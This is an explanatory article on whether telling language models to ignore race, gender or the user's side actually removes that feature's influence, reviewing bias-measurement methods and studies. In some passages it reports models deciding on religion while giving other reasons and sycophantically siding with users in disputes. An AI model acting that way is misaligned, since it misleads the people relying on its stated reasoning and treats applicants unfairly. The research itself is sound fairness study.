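# Does telling a language model to ignore a feature stop that feature from affecting its decisions?

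## What it would mean for a model to disregard a feature

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now use them to help make decisions about other people, such as whom to interview, which loan to approve, or who is right in a quarrel. A feature is any information available to the model that could affect its decision, such as an applicant's gender. Users often want a feature to play no part in the decision, and the simplest way to ask for that is a disregard instruction, a sentence that tells the model to ignore the feature or to decide as if it did not have that information.

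Consider a bank that has a model screen loan applications. One application lists the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and states that he is Black. The prompt, meaning all the text the model receives, ends with a line that Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used in their experiments: "Please IGNORE all gender and race information, and answer with either 'yes' or 'no.'" The model answers "no". A manager asks whether it ignored the applicant's race. If the bank's engineer replies that it did, she could mean any of the following:

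- The model says that race played no part, or gives reasons that leave race out.
- Applicants of different races fare equally well on average when their applications are otherwise identical.
- The model gave this applicant the decision it would have given him had the application never stated his race, and it does the same for everyone else.
- Nothing inside the model still carries the information that he is Black.

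Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and a model can satisfy one of them while failing the next.

### How a model arrives at its answer

A model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then processes these lists in a series of steps called layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. After some layers, a word's activations can carry information from its context, such as whose debt the word "debt" refers to and how large it is.

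At the end of the stack the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. On a yes/no question, then, one can read off more than the answer. Christian and Mazor use the difference between two logits:

score = logit("yes") − logit("no") = ln( P("yes") / P("no") )

At a score of 0, the two answers are equally likely. At +2, "yes" has about 88 percent of the probability that the two answers share, and at −2 it has about 12 percent. The score also shows shifts that don't change the answer. If it moves from +6 to +10, the answer is still a firm "yes", although something in the prompt has plainly affected the model.

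Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the decision because the model uses it as input when producing the final word. But the final word can also depend on activations from the original application, so the chain of thought may not mention everything that influenced the decision.

A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it processes any text. Developers can adjust the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on chosen examples. For instance, a bank could fine-tune a model on pairs of applications that differ only in race and reward it for giving both the same answer.

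### Where the four claims come apart

A feature can change a model's decision without appearing in the model's stated reasons, so checking those reasons may not reveal its influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such features. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, played a loan officer and read two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either case. It treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in one application and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4 percent of responses cited religion as a reason. The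 average effect was small, and nobody had told the model to ignore religion.

A model can treat groups equally even when mentioning the feature changes many of its individual decisions. Suppose the model would approve two of four applicants if it never learned their race. When the prompt states their race and tells the model to ignore it, the model approves all four, whichever race is stated. The group gap, the average difference in decisions between groups that differ only in the feature, is zero, but half of the decisions have changed.

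Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one condition, the models saw a full scenario, then a version without race or gender, and were asked to consider only the second version. Race and gender were then no longer statistically significant predictors of the scores. But individual scores moved further from those the same models gave when they had never seen the information. The average distance was 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, compared with 1.34 and 3.85 when the models received no such request.

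Which of the two matters depends on what the bank wants. If the bank is worried about discrimination, a uniform shift toward "yes" puts no group at a disadvantage, and the bank can correct for it by raising its threshold for approval. Christian and Mazor consider the related case of models that side with the user in a dispute, and hold that errors in one person's favor do not make up for errors against another. The same seems true for loan applicants, since each has their own loan at stake.

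A model can also suppress a feature, which means that the feature stays represented in its activations but does not affect its output. Suppose the model turns the applicant down, as it would have done without knowing his race, and the manager then types, "What race was the applicant?" The model can answer correctly because it encoded his race along with the rest of the application. Suppression is all the bank needs for a single loan, but it is less reliable if the wording of the prompt may change, since information that is still present can then affect the decision.

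The claims do support one another in the other direction, except for claims about the model's account of its decision. If the model retains no information about an applicant's race, his race cannot affect the decision, although the procedure that removed the information might. If every decision matches the one the model would have made without knowing the applicant's race, two applications that differ only in stated race must get the same answer, and the group gap on such pairs is zero. But the model could still report that it had weighed the applicant's race when race made no difference to the decision.

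### Proxies

The phrase "without the information" is unclear, because deleting the word "Black" from the application does not remove everything that points to the applicant's race. His name, address, or college may still suggest it. A detail from which someone can infer the feature is called a proxy.

Proxies are hard to remove. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a test on job applications from which the researchers had deleted each applicant's name, pronouns, title and college. They used a standard OpenAI tool to convert the remaining text into lists of numbers, then predicted race and gender from those numbers. The predictions were still quite accurate, though less so than with the full applications.

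A model's decision can match the one it would make if race were not stated and still depend on race, because the model may infer race from the rest of the file. Whether an instruction to disregard a feature should also cover its proxies depends partly on what the user wants, and some proxies are also legitimate evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model, QwQ-32B, favored job candidates with better Spanish without giving that as a reason. Better Spanish can be a qualification for the job as well as a hint of ethnicity.

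### Why disregarding is hard in principle

If the bank approves every applicant whose debt payments take up less than a third of their income, ignoring race is easy. The rule doesn't use race, so anyone can apply it regardless of what else they know about the applicant. Ignoring race is harder when the decision requires judgment, such as whether an applicant's account of a missed payment is convincing, or whether a short employment record suggests bad luck or unreliability. These judgments depend on an overall impression of the applicant, and a decider who has read the applicant's race cannot simply examine that impression and see which part of it came from knowing it.

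Christian and Mazor describe the task as approximating the decision the decider would have made without knowing the feature. To do this, a model has to estimate which way the feature shifted its decision and by how much, then subtract that shift. Suppose the model would give a Black loan applicant a score of +1 without knowing their race, and the mention of race lowers the score to −0.5. If the model has learned that lenders generally underrate Black applicants, it might add 3 points and arrive at +2.5. The score would then be 1.5 points too high, an error as large as the one it was meant to correct.

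Usually, a language model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. When the instruction comes at the end of the prompt, as in the bank's case, the model has already processed everything after the statement of race using that statement as context. The instruction cannot change those earlier activations, only how the model uses them afterwards.

Christian and Mazor doubt that more capable models will avoid the problem, because as the model that does the simulating grows, so does the model it has to simulate. This argument is only suggestive. To disregard a feature, a model has to reproduce only the difference the feature makes, not its whole decision process, and a more capable model may also be better at sticking to explicit criteria. Experiments are needed to find out how well models do.

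### Hindsight and inadmissible evidence

Psychologists have studied the same task in people for half a century, mostly in research on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, gave volunteers two-choice general knowledge questions with the correct answer circled, and asked them to respond as they would have done had they not seen it. People who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 0.526, while those who had seen them and were trying to respond as if they had not gave 0.622. A group that also read a plea to work as hard as possible averaged 0.618, and a group that got an explanation of the bias, a worked example and advice to think of reasons for the wrong answer averaged 0.631. Fischhoff's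 explanation was that people fit a new fact into everything else they know at once and without noticing, so they have no earlier state of mind to go back to.

*Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that people who fail to disregard an answer they know are mostly unwilling rather than unable. In its studies of a similar task, about 70 percent of participants thought that using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, and only participants who wanted to use it showed the bias. This does not easily explain the result from Fischhoff's last group, whom he had asked to do everything they could to avoid the bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found that people lowered their probability estimates when they were asked to judge in hindsight and then in foresight, so they can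 set aside at least some of what they know. Inability and unwillingness probably both play a part.

Courts depend on this ability when jurors hear inadmissible evidence, which the judge usually tells them to disregard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the instruction does not eliminate the effect of the evidence. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007) note in their summary in *Criminological Highlights* that verdicts did not return to the level of jurors who had never heard the evidence. Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for the ruling, such as the evidence being unreliable.

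*Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) concludes that instructions to disregard evidence probably do work, though imperfectly and better under some conditions than others. Lawyers often take such results to mean that the instruction is useless, but some of the experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither, which tests whether the instruction works perfectly. Testing whether it works at all requires comparing jurors who heard the evidence with and without the instruction. The effect that remained after the instruction was small in the pooled studies. The same argument applies to language models.

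In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), 624 mock jurors read about a killing in a bar fight. Hearing about the defendant's old conviction made no significant difference to verdicts, and neither did an instruction to disregard it. The paper counts this as another failure of such instructions, but the conviction had no clear effect for the instruction to remove.

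Researchers studying people can only compare groups, because a juror who has heard a confession cannot hear the same trial again without knowing about it. With a model, a bank can run the same application twice, once with the applicant's race and once without it.

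## How the influence of a feature is measured

To measure what a feature does to a decision, a researcher changes one part of the prompt and keeps the rest fixed. Write the model's score as f(x, a, I), where:

- x is the case, meaning everything in the application apart from the feature
- a is the value of the feature, such as "Black" or "white", or "absent" if the prompt does not state it
- I is the disregard instruction, or "none" if the prompt does not contain one

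The score can be a probability, a salary, a rating or the difference in logits that Christian and Mazor use, and the choice of score can determine what a study finds. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B for career advice, changing only a sentence about the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, so a score based on refusals would show no influence. But GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", in its advice to younger men.

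### The group gap and the blinded deviation

The group gap compares two values of the feature under the same instruction:

group gap = f(x, a, I) − f(x, a′, I)

The blinded deviation compares the score under the instruction with the blinded baseline, which is the same model's score when the prompt contains neither the feature nor the instruction:

blinded deviation = | f(x, a, I) − f(x, absent, none) |

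Researchers average both over many cases.

Suppose the bank has two applicants whose blinded scores are +1 and −1. It then adds their race and an instruction to ignore it. The first applicant now scores +3 whether the application describes him as Black or white, and the second scores −3 either way. The group gap is 0 for both applicants, but the blinded deviation is 2 for both. The absolute value matters because the signed differences of +2 and −2 would average to zero. Neither answer has changed, but the first applicant's probability of a "yes" has risen from 73 to 95 percent. If the bank only approves applicants above 90 percent, he now gets a loan he would not have got before.

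An average gap between groups can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. If a model favors women by 2 points in one case and men by 2 points in another, the average gap is zero even though gender affected both decisions. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, using 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in gender and first name. When Google's Gemini-3-Flash was told not to let demographics influence its judgment, the gap between the shares of women and men it rated highly urgent fell from 2.1 to 0.6 percentage points. But the share of pairs in which the man and the woman got different ratings stayed at 11.7 percent. Counting such pairs, or averaging the absolute size of the gap in each pair, detects effects that cancel out in the plain average.

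### What the instruction does on its own

A large blinded deviation may not be the feature's fault. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answers, and an instruction to ignore race might make a model more cautious or more generous with everyone. To separate the two influences, one needs the model's score when it gets the instruction but the application does not state the feature. The signed difference then splits into two parts:

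f(x, a, I) − f(x, absent, none) = [ f(x, a, I) − f(x, absent, I) ] + [ f(x, absent, I) − f(x, absent, none) ]

The first bracket is the feature's remaining effect, and the second is the instruction's side effect.

In the example, suppose the two applicants also score +3 and −3 when they get the instruction and their applications don't state their race. Then their race has no remaining effect, and the instruction alone made the model more extreme. If they score +1 and −1 instead, the instruction has no side effect, and mentioning any race moves the scores. The group gap and the blinded deviation are the same in both situations, but in the first the bank could try rewording the instruction, while in the second it would do better to remove race from the application. The two effects can also cancel. A remaining effect of −2 and a side effect of +2 give a blinded deviation of zero, so the instruction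 would look perfect for that applicant.

The instruction's side effect doesn't change the gap between groups, because both groups get the same instruction. Researchers therefore don't need this control if they only want to know whether a model treats groups differently, but they need it to claim that a model told to ignore a feature still doesn't decide as if it had never seen the feature.

Christian and Mazor make that claim but do not report the control. Their appendix gives the wording of every instruction, and they attach these only to scenarios that state race and gender. They found that telling the models to ignore this information raised the average blinded deviation by 1.15 logits for Qwen and 0.79 for GPT-4.1. Some of that increase could be a side effect. For Qwen, they also wrote the opening words of the answer, which differed between conditions. Without an instruction, these words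 included "if I had to choose between 'yes' and 'no,'" and with the instruction they included "ignoring gender and race". The first wording may make the answer less confident whatever the scenario contains.

Young and Matthews tested a fairness instruction on full patient descriptions and removed the demographic details in a separate condition. They note that their prompts do not cover every combination. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had small models decide whether to admit university applicants whose names suggested their race. When they added a sentence rejecting affirmative action, Google's Gemma 2B rejected every applicant, so the gap between groups was zero and the acceptance rate fell by 55 percentage points. Gemma would probably also have rejected applicants without names, which would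 make nearly all of the drop a side effect, but Nguyen and Tan did not test any such applicants.

The control is a little awkward to run because a model told to "ignore the applicant's race" when the application never states it may take the instruction as a hint that race is relevant. Replacing the race with "[REDACTED]" would let the instruction make sense. Christian and Mazor mention this option for their scenarios but did not use it. Comparing results with the race omitted and with it redacted would show how much this matters.

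Gemma's blanket rejections also show why a researcher should check that the model still responds to what it is supposed to use. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included this check in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They had models play a user who liked either risk or safety, and told them that the user had no preference about colors. Switching the user's attitude to risk should then have no effect on the choice of a phone case's color, but it should still affect the choice between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. To pass, a prompt had to preserve at least 90 percent of the wanted effect.

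### Noise

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, even when set to always choose the most likely word. Christian and Mazor averaged each GPT-4.1 score over 50 identical requests because the model's probabilities varied so much between them. This noise affects the blinded deviation more than the group gap, because random errors cancel in an average of signed differences but not of absolute ones. If every score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the average blinded deviation will be about 1.13σ even if neither the feature nor the instruction has any effect. Averaging 50 requests makes σ about seven times smaller.

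Noise can also produce flips. In Young and Matthews's study, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different ratings to the man and the woman in 12.0 percent of pairs. Removing the name, age and gender should have made the two descriptions in each pair identical, yet the model still rated 11.9 percent of pairs differently. Most of DeepSeek's flips were therefore probably noise, although Young and Matthews describe the result as blinding having no effect on the flip rate. Gemini-3-Flash rated 11.7 percent of pairs differently before blinding and 0.5 percent after. When it received the same description twice, it changed its rating in only 2 of 499 cases, so most of its flips before blinding were responses to the details that blinding removed.

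When a model is noisy, the direction of the flips is better evidence of a feature's influence than their number. When DeepSeek could see the patient's gender, the woman got the less urgent rating in about two thirds of the flips, but after blinding, the flips split evenly. Noise alone should not favor men, so gender (perhaps together with age or name) affected some of DeepSeek's ratings.

Researchers can estimate the background rate with a placebo, a change that should make no difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes a test that sorts several names associated with the same race and gender into made-up groups, so any gap between the groups is a false alarm. Young and Matthews similarly tested DeepSeek by replacing patients' names with others associated with the same race and gender. This changed 9.9 percent of its ratings, about as many as changing the gender did, but not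 consistently in either direction.

### Changing the input

The tests so far all change the prompt. A researcher can swap one value of the feature for another, which gives the group gap, or delete the feature, which gives the blinded baseline. Both work on any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret. They also measure influence directly, because if two prompts differ in one word and their scores differ by more than noise, that word caused the difference.

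A null result is harder to interpret because it applies only to the cases and wording the researcher tried and cannot rule out that the model is suppressing the feature.

It is also hard to build pairs that differ in only one respect. Christian and Mazor started from a dataset of 9,450 prompts that researchers at Anthropic had generated with a language model. They sorted the prompts into sets that should have differed only in race, but 91 percent of the sets also differed in some other way. In a scenario about military recruiting, 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men were described as "young", while white and Native American men of the same age were "not young". In another scenario, the version about a Native American woman had five typing errors and the version about a white man had none. A model that favored one of these people might have been reacting to the typing errors. Christian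 and Mazor rewrote the scenarios as fixed templates with slots for race, gender and pronouns.

Deleting a feature raises a different difficulty because a model may guess what is missing. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to guess the race of users who had given no sign of it. LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B guessed "white" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that it did not know. If a model also assumes that applicants are white when it makes decisions, its blinded baseline will resemble its decisions about white applicants, and the blinded deviation will look small for them and large for everyone else. The baseline is still the decision the model makes without the information, but it isn't necessarily neutral, and a bank shouldn't assume that it is fair.

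### What a name or a label signals

Many studies use names to signal race. They follow a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with names that suggested different races, and found that the names affected how often employers called back. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that the method is useful because the qualifications stay the same, but that a name rarely signals only race.

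*AgentFairBench* (2026) reports how models and people classified the names in one such test. The models all assigned the same race to each name, but they differed on social class. One model rated 93 percent of the names associated with Black people as lower in status, the Chinese model Qwen rated none of them that way, and a panel of people did so for 56 percent. If a model then scores applicants with these names lower, it may be responding to their apparent class. A bank that is concerned about how it treats applicants called Lakisha should consider every effect of the name on the decision. But if the bank wants to know whether an instruction to ignore race has worked, an effect of apparent class does not show that the model failed to follow it.

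Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different signals of race lead to the same conclusions. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on race or gender. The signal was a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation by a Black or white person, or a rewriting of the question in African American English. For each prompt, they measured how far the signal moved the answer from the one given without a signal. Across prompts, these shifts correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of signal, but at only 0.66 between users of the same race with different types of signal.

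The format of the prompts may partly explain why the type of signal appears to matter much more than race. Names and explicit statements came in an extra line at the top of the prompt, which prompts without a signal did not have, and that line could change the answers for Black and white users alike. Comparing Black and white users who had the same type of signal is more informative because the effect of the extra line cancels out. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced statistically clear racial gaps in opposite directions. About a third of the time, researchers who used only one type of signal would have found a gap in a different direction from the one most signals showed.

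One reason is that models often fail to infer race from a name. LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users about 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 5 to 36 percent of the time when it gave a name, depending on the model and the list of names. *AgentFairBench* found perfect agreement, but its models judged the names on their own, while in Tonneau and colleagues' study a first name came with a question about something else. A model can clearly associate a name with a race when asked about it and still be little influenced by that name in a long application.

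A signal can also affect the answer without the model inferring anything about race. OLMo2-7B never guessed that users who wrote in African American English were Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Telling OLMo2-7B to ignore the user's race might not reduce that effect, because it may be responding to the grammar. For the same reason, an instruction that closes the gap when an application states the applicant's race may not close it when only the name or writing style suggests it.

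Stating race outright avoids the ambiguity of names, but the unusual wording may skew the results. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, inserted racial labels into sentences and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many of the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than sentences about most other groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects real hostility. English texts usually mention that someone is Black but leave it unsaid that someone is white, so a phrase such as "a white cartoonist" is unusual, and they suspect that this affects the classifications. They have not tested this explanation, and doing so would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels everyone's race equally often.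 As an easier check, they propose comparing the labeled sentence with the same sentence without a label, or with a placeholder where the race would go.

### Whether race can be switched at all

Some philosophers and legal scholars object that no choice of signal could fix these tests, because race cannot be changed while everything else stays the same. In their view, being Black in the United States consists partly of where people live, which schools were open to them, how lenders have treated them, and how others interpret what they do. If so, it is unclear who "the same applicant, but white" would be. A white applicant with the same address, schooling and credit history would have acquired them differently, and they might be evidence of different things about him. On this view, a test that holds these facts fixed leaves out much of what race is, so a group gap of zero would be weak evidence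 about discrimination.

The usual reply is that these tests change a text, not a person. A researcher can give the model the same application with "Black" or "white" in it and determine whether the score depends on that word, without settling what race is. That dependence is also what matters for a disregard instruction, which tells the model not to use something it has read.

This reply seems right, but it limits what the tests can establish. They measure the effect of a word or a name, and calling that "the effect of race" overstates what they show. A bank's model could ignore the word "Black" and still rely on proxies such as addresses. The reply is also less convincing for names and dialects than for explicit statements of race. When a name suggests both race and class, deciding which of its effects count as effects of race requires a view about what race is.

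### Changing the activations

With a model whose weights are public, researchers can change the feature inside the model instead of in the text. They run it on many prompts that differ in the feature and look for a concept direction, a direction in the space of activations along which the two groups of prompts differ. If h is the list of activations at some layer and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove the direction or add some multiple α of it:

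removing: h′ = h − (h · d) d

adding: h′ = h + α d

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the first was +3 for applications from Black people and −3 for otherwise identical applications from white people. The direction for race is then (1, 0). If a Black applicant's activations are (3, 2), removing the direction gives (0, 2). Adding −6 times the direction instead gives (−3, 2), as if the application had stated the applicant was white. The model then continues from the altered activations, and the researcher checks whether the decision changes.

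Real models may spread a feature over many directions. Nguyen and Tan searched for a whole set of them, a subspace, that carried the race suggested by an applicant's name. They took the activations for one applicant, replaced the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part for another applicant, and left the rest alone:

h′ = (part of h outside the subspace, from applicant 1) + (part of h inside the subspace, from applicant 2)

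The subspace was adjusted so that intervening on it would, as often as possible, have the same effect on the decision as giving the first applicant the second applicant's name. On new applications, the two changes had the same effect 74 to 85 percent of the time.

If removing a direction changes the decision, the decision depended on something in that direction, but this may not be the feature alone. A direction found by swapping names may contain class as well as race, because names can signal both. The direction may also not work on other prompts. Nguyen and Tan found that using their subspace to reduce bias could stop working when they changed the prompt's format or stated race explicitly.

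Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a feature by removing the feature's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes. If nothing changes, the model may not be using the feature, or it may have a second copy of it elsewhere. Being able to read a feature from the activations is weaker evidence that the model uses it, since the model may be suppressing it.

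Adding a direction, which researchers call steering, shows whether the rest of the model can respond to the feature. This can help detect suppression: if swapping "Black" for "white" in the text has no effect on the decision but adding the direction does, the model may be suppressing an influence that could return. The result depends on the size of α, however. A large enough α produces activations that no real application would cause, and a change in the decision is then little evidence of how the model normally works.

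Researchers can also cut the connection through which a feature reaches the decision. Ren and colleagues stopped their models from drawing on the description of the user while processing the question and its options. This reduced the unwanted influence of the user's attitude to risk on choices such as color by 72 to 88 percent, so most of that influence had come through the connection. But it also weakened the attitude's influence on choices that were supposed to depend on it.

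## Telling a model to ignore race, gender or the user's side

Changing a model's activations requires access to its weights. Most users control only the prompt, so telling the model to ignore a feature is often the only remedy they can try. Such instructions worked well in the first large test but have mostly done worse in later ones, partly because researchers used harder prompts and partly because they measured different things.

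### An early success

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the 9,450 prompts that Christian and Mazor later repaired. The prompts cover 70 yes/no decisions, from approving a loan to granting parole, and state each person's age, race and gender. The model tested was Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which is now more than three years old.

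The discrimination score is the difference in the logit of approval between a person from a given group and a 60-year-old white man. If the model has a 50 percent chance of approving him, a score of +1 means it has a 73 percent chance of approving the other person. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavored people over 60.

Tamkin and colleagues then added different sentences to the end of the prompts. In one version, "Illegal to discriminate", they wrote that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, that this also ruled out favoring historically disadvantaged groups, and that either kind of discrimination would have legal consequences. In another, "Ignore demographics", they told the model that the full profile was included only because of "a technical quirk in our system". They asked it to imagine a profile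 without the protected characteristics and make the decision it would have made from that profile.

With either text, the average score over seven characteristics fell to about 0.15. A score of that size raises a probability of 50 percent to 54 percent. The model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with those it made without the instruction, so it had not started giving everyone the same answer.

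However, a high correlation doesn't rule out a large change. If an instruction raised every score by 3 points, the correlation would be perfect, but many rejections would become approvals. The comparison also used the model's original decisions, which race and gender had already influenced, rather than decisions made without that information. The result is good evidence that the instructions shrank the gap between groups for Claude 2.0, but it doesn't show whether the model decided as if it had never seen the information.

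The prompts had flaws, including two scenarios where a "yes" was bad for the person. These flaws cannot easily explain why the score dropped, because Claude 2.0 received the same texts with and without the instruction.

The style of a case affected the score about as much as the choice of instruction did. The gaps were smaller when the case was written as a formal bulleted list and larger when the writer sounded emotional, so an instruction that works in one format might do less in another.

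Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the same scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch, and got smaller reductions. Their best instruction set out rules of equality, described the model as an expert in unbiased decisions, and told it to identify the relevant information before deciding. It reduced the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27 percent on average. Every instruction helped GPT-4o in English, but not all helped GPT-3.5. On average, the instructions reduced the gap by 15 percent when the prompt stated the person's background and gender, and by 9 percent when only a name suggested them.

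Part of the contrast with Claude 2.0 may come from how the two studies measured gaps. Tamkin and colleagues averaged signed gaps over all scenarios, so opposite preferences could cancel out. Huijzer and Chen averaged the largest gap within each scenario, which prevents this. An instruction could therefore bring the first measure close to zero while leaving much of the second.

### Smaller gaps, larger deviations

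Christian and Mazor measured both the group gap and the blinded deviation. They kept 65 of the scenarios and wrote each one for every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote 65 blinded versions that mentioned neither race nor gender. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and GPT-4.1, which was close to the best available when OpenAI released it in 2025 but no longer is.

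One instruction told the models not to discriminate, another told them to ignore race and gender, and a third asked what they would have decided "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person". All three partly reduced the models' preferences between groups, except that the second and third slightly increased Qwen's preference for women. Both models still favored Black people under every instruction.

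The blinded deviation went up in every case. These are the averages in logits:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions also changed how the models treated everyone, so the gaps could shrink while the deviations grew. When told to ignore race and gender, both models gave higher average scores than when blinded. Asking what the model would have decided made "yes" much more likely, especially in scenarios where the blinded answer was "no". One possible explanation, which Christian and Mazor did not test, is that the models learned to associate discrimination with leniency because people who bring it up are usually worried about unfair rejections.

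The instructions were also not tested on blinded scenarios, so some of the increase may be a side effect. Either way, the shift is a problem for a bank that wants to keep its usual standards. The averages also don't show how many answers changed.

In some scenarios the instruction reversed a preference. When asked whether a student should receive a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favored women by 1.95 when told to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the student's gender and race. Qwen favored women by 0.22 without an instruction, but favored men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. Christian and Mazor chose this scenario as an illustration, so it does not show how common reversals are.

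### Taking sides in a dispute

A user who asks a model to settle a dispute may want it to ignore which side is theirs. Models often fail to do this by default, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, dirty dishes, inheritance and child custody. Each had two accounts of the same facts, one from each party. The prompt always contained both accounts in full, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" and the order of the accounts changed. The model had to answer "You" or "Them". The gap for a dispute between parties A and B is then:

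gap = (support for A when A is the user) − (support for A when B is the user)

Support is again a difference between two logits. A model that judged only the content would have a gap of zero, even if it strongly preferred one party's position.

The average gap was 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. In an evenly balanced dispute, a gap of 9.34 means the model sides with the user with about 99 percent probability, whichever party the user is. Some of the gap may come from a preference for the word "You" over "Them", which the design cannot separate from a preference for the user. But the answer words were the same under every instruction, so a preference for one word alone would not explain a change from one instruction to another.

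Qwen's gap stayed above 11 logits whatever the instruction, but GPT-4.1's changed more. When the user wrote "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me", or asked it to answer as if it didn't know this, its average gap fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. When the user told it not to be sycophantic or biased in their favor, the gap became −5.94 logits. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 would side against the user in an evenly balanced dispute with a probability of about 95 percent.

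### Why models overcorrect

A model overcorrects when an instruction to ignore a feature makes that feature affect its decision in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1 did this on average in the disputes, and both models did it in the scholarship scenario.

The wording may be partly responsible. An instruction not to be biased "in my favor" indicates which way to adjust but not how far, so a model can overshoot. The request to ignore who the user was didn't specify a direction, and it did not turn GPT-4.1 against the user on average. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only one wording of each kind.

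The right correction also differs from case to case. Suppose a model favors the user by 12 logits in one dispute and by 2 in another. If an instruction shifts both by 7 logits toward the other party, the model will favor the user by 5 in the first dispute and the other party by 5 in the second. Its average bias is now zero, but it is still biased in both disputes, and more biased in the second than before.

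For GPT-4.1, the averages and test statistics that Christian and Mazor report imply that the gap had a standard deviation across disputes of about 7.9 logits without an instruction and 8.5 with the instruction not to be sycophantic. The instruction moved the average gap by more than 15 logits but did not reduce the spread. Even if it had lowered every gap by exactly 9.34 logits, making the average zero, a typical dispute would still have had a gap of about 6 logits in one direction or the other. To do better, a model would have to work out how much the user's identity affected it in each dispute, and Christian and Mazor think models cannot do this kind of self-simulation well.

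Overcorrection may also begin in training, before anyone writes an instruction. The models in these tests favored women and Black people, although earlier research found that employers discriminated against both groups. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training Claude to counter racism and sexism may have taught it to favor the affected groups in general, and Huijzer and Chen suspect the same of OpenAI's models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) supports this, reporting that alignment training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm, shifts the model's internal representations of race and gender toward hiring. But it shifts the representation of disability away from hiring, and the models penalize disabled candidates, so training has not simply taught them to favor every disadvantaged group.

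If a model has learned to favor certain groups when discrimination comes up, a reminder not to discriminate could strengthen that preference. That would fit Qwen's larger preference for women, but not the drop in Claude 2.0's scores. A user can try to prevent this effect by explicitly ruling out discrimination in either direction, as Tamkin and colleagues did.

### Prompts that resemble real hiring

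*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt is more like one an employer would write. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked eight models whether to interview each candidate.

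Every prompt contained one of four texts against bias:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- the "Illegal to discriminate" text from Tamkin and colleagues, slightly adapted
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as requirements that might exclude protected groups without good reason
- a long statement on fair hiring, which warns that models may favor one group even with good intentions

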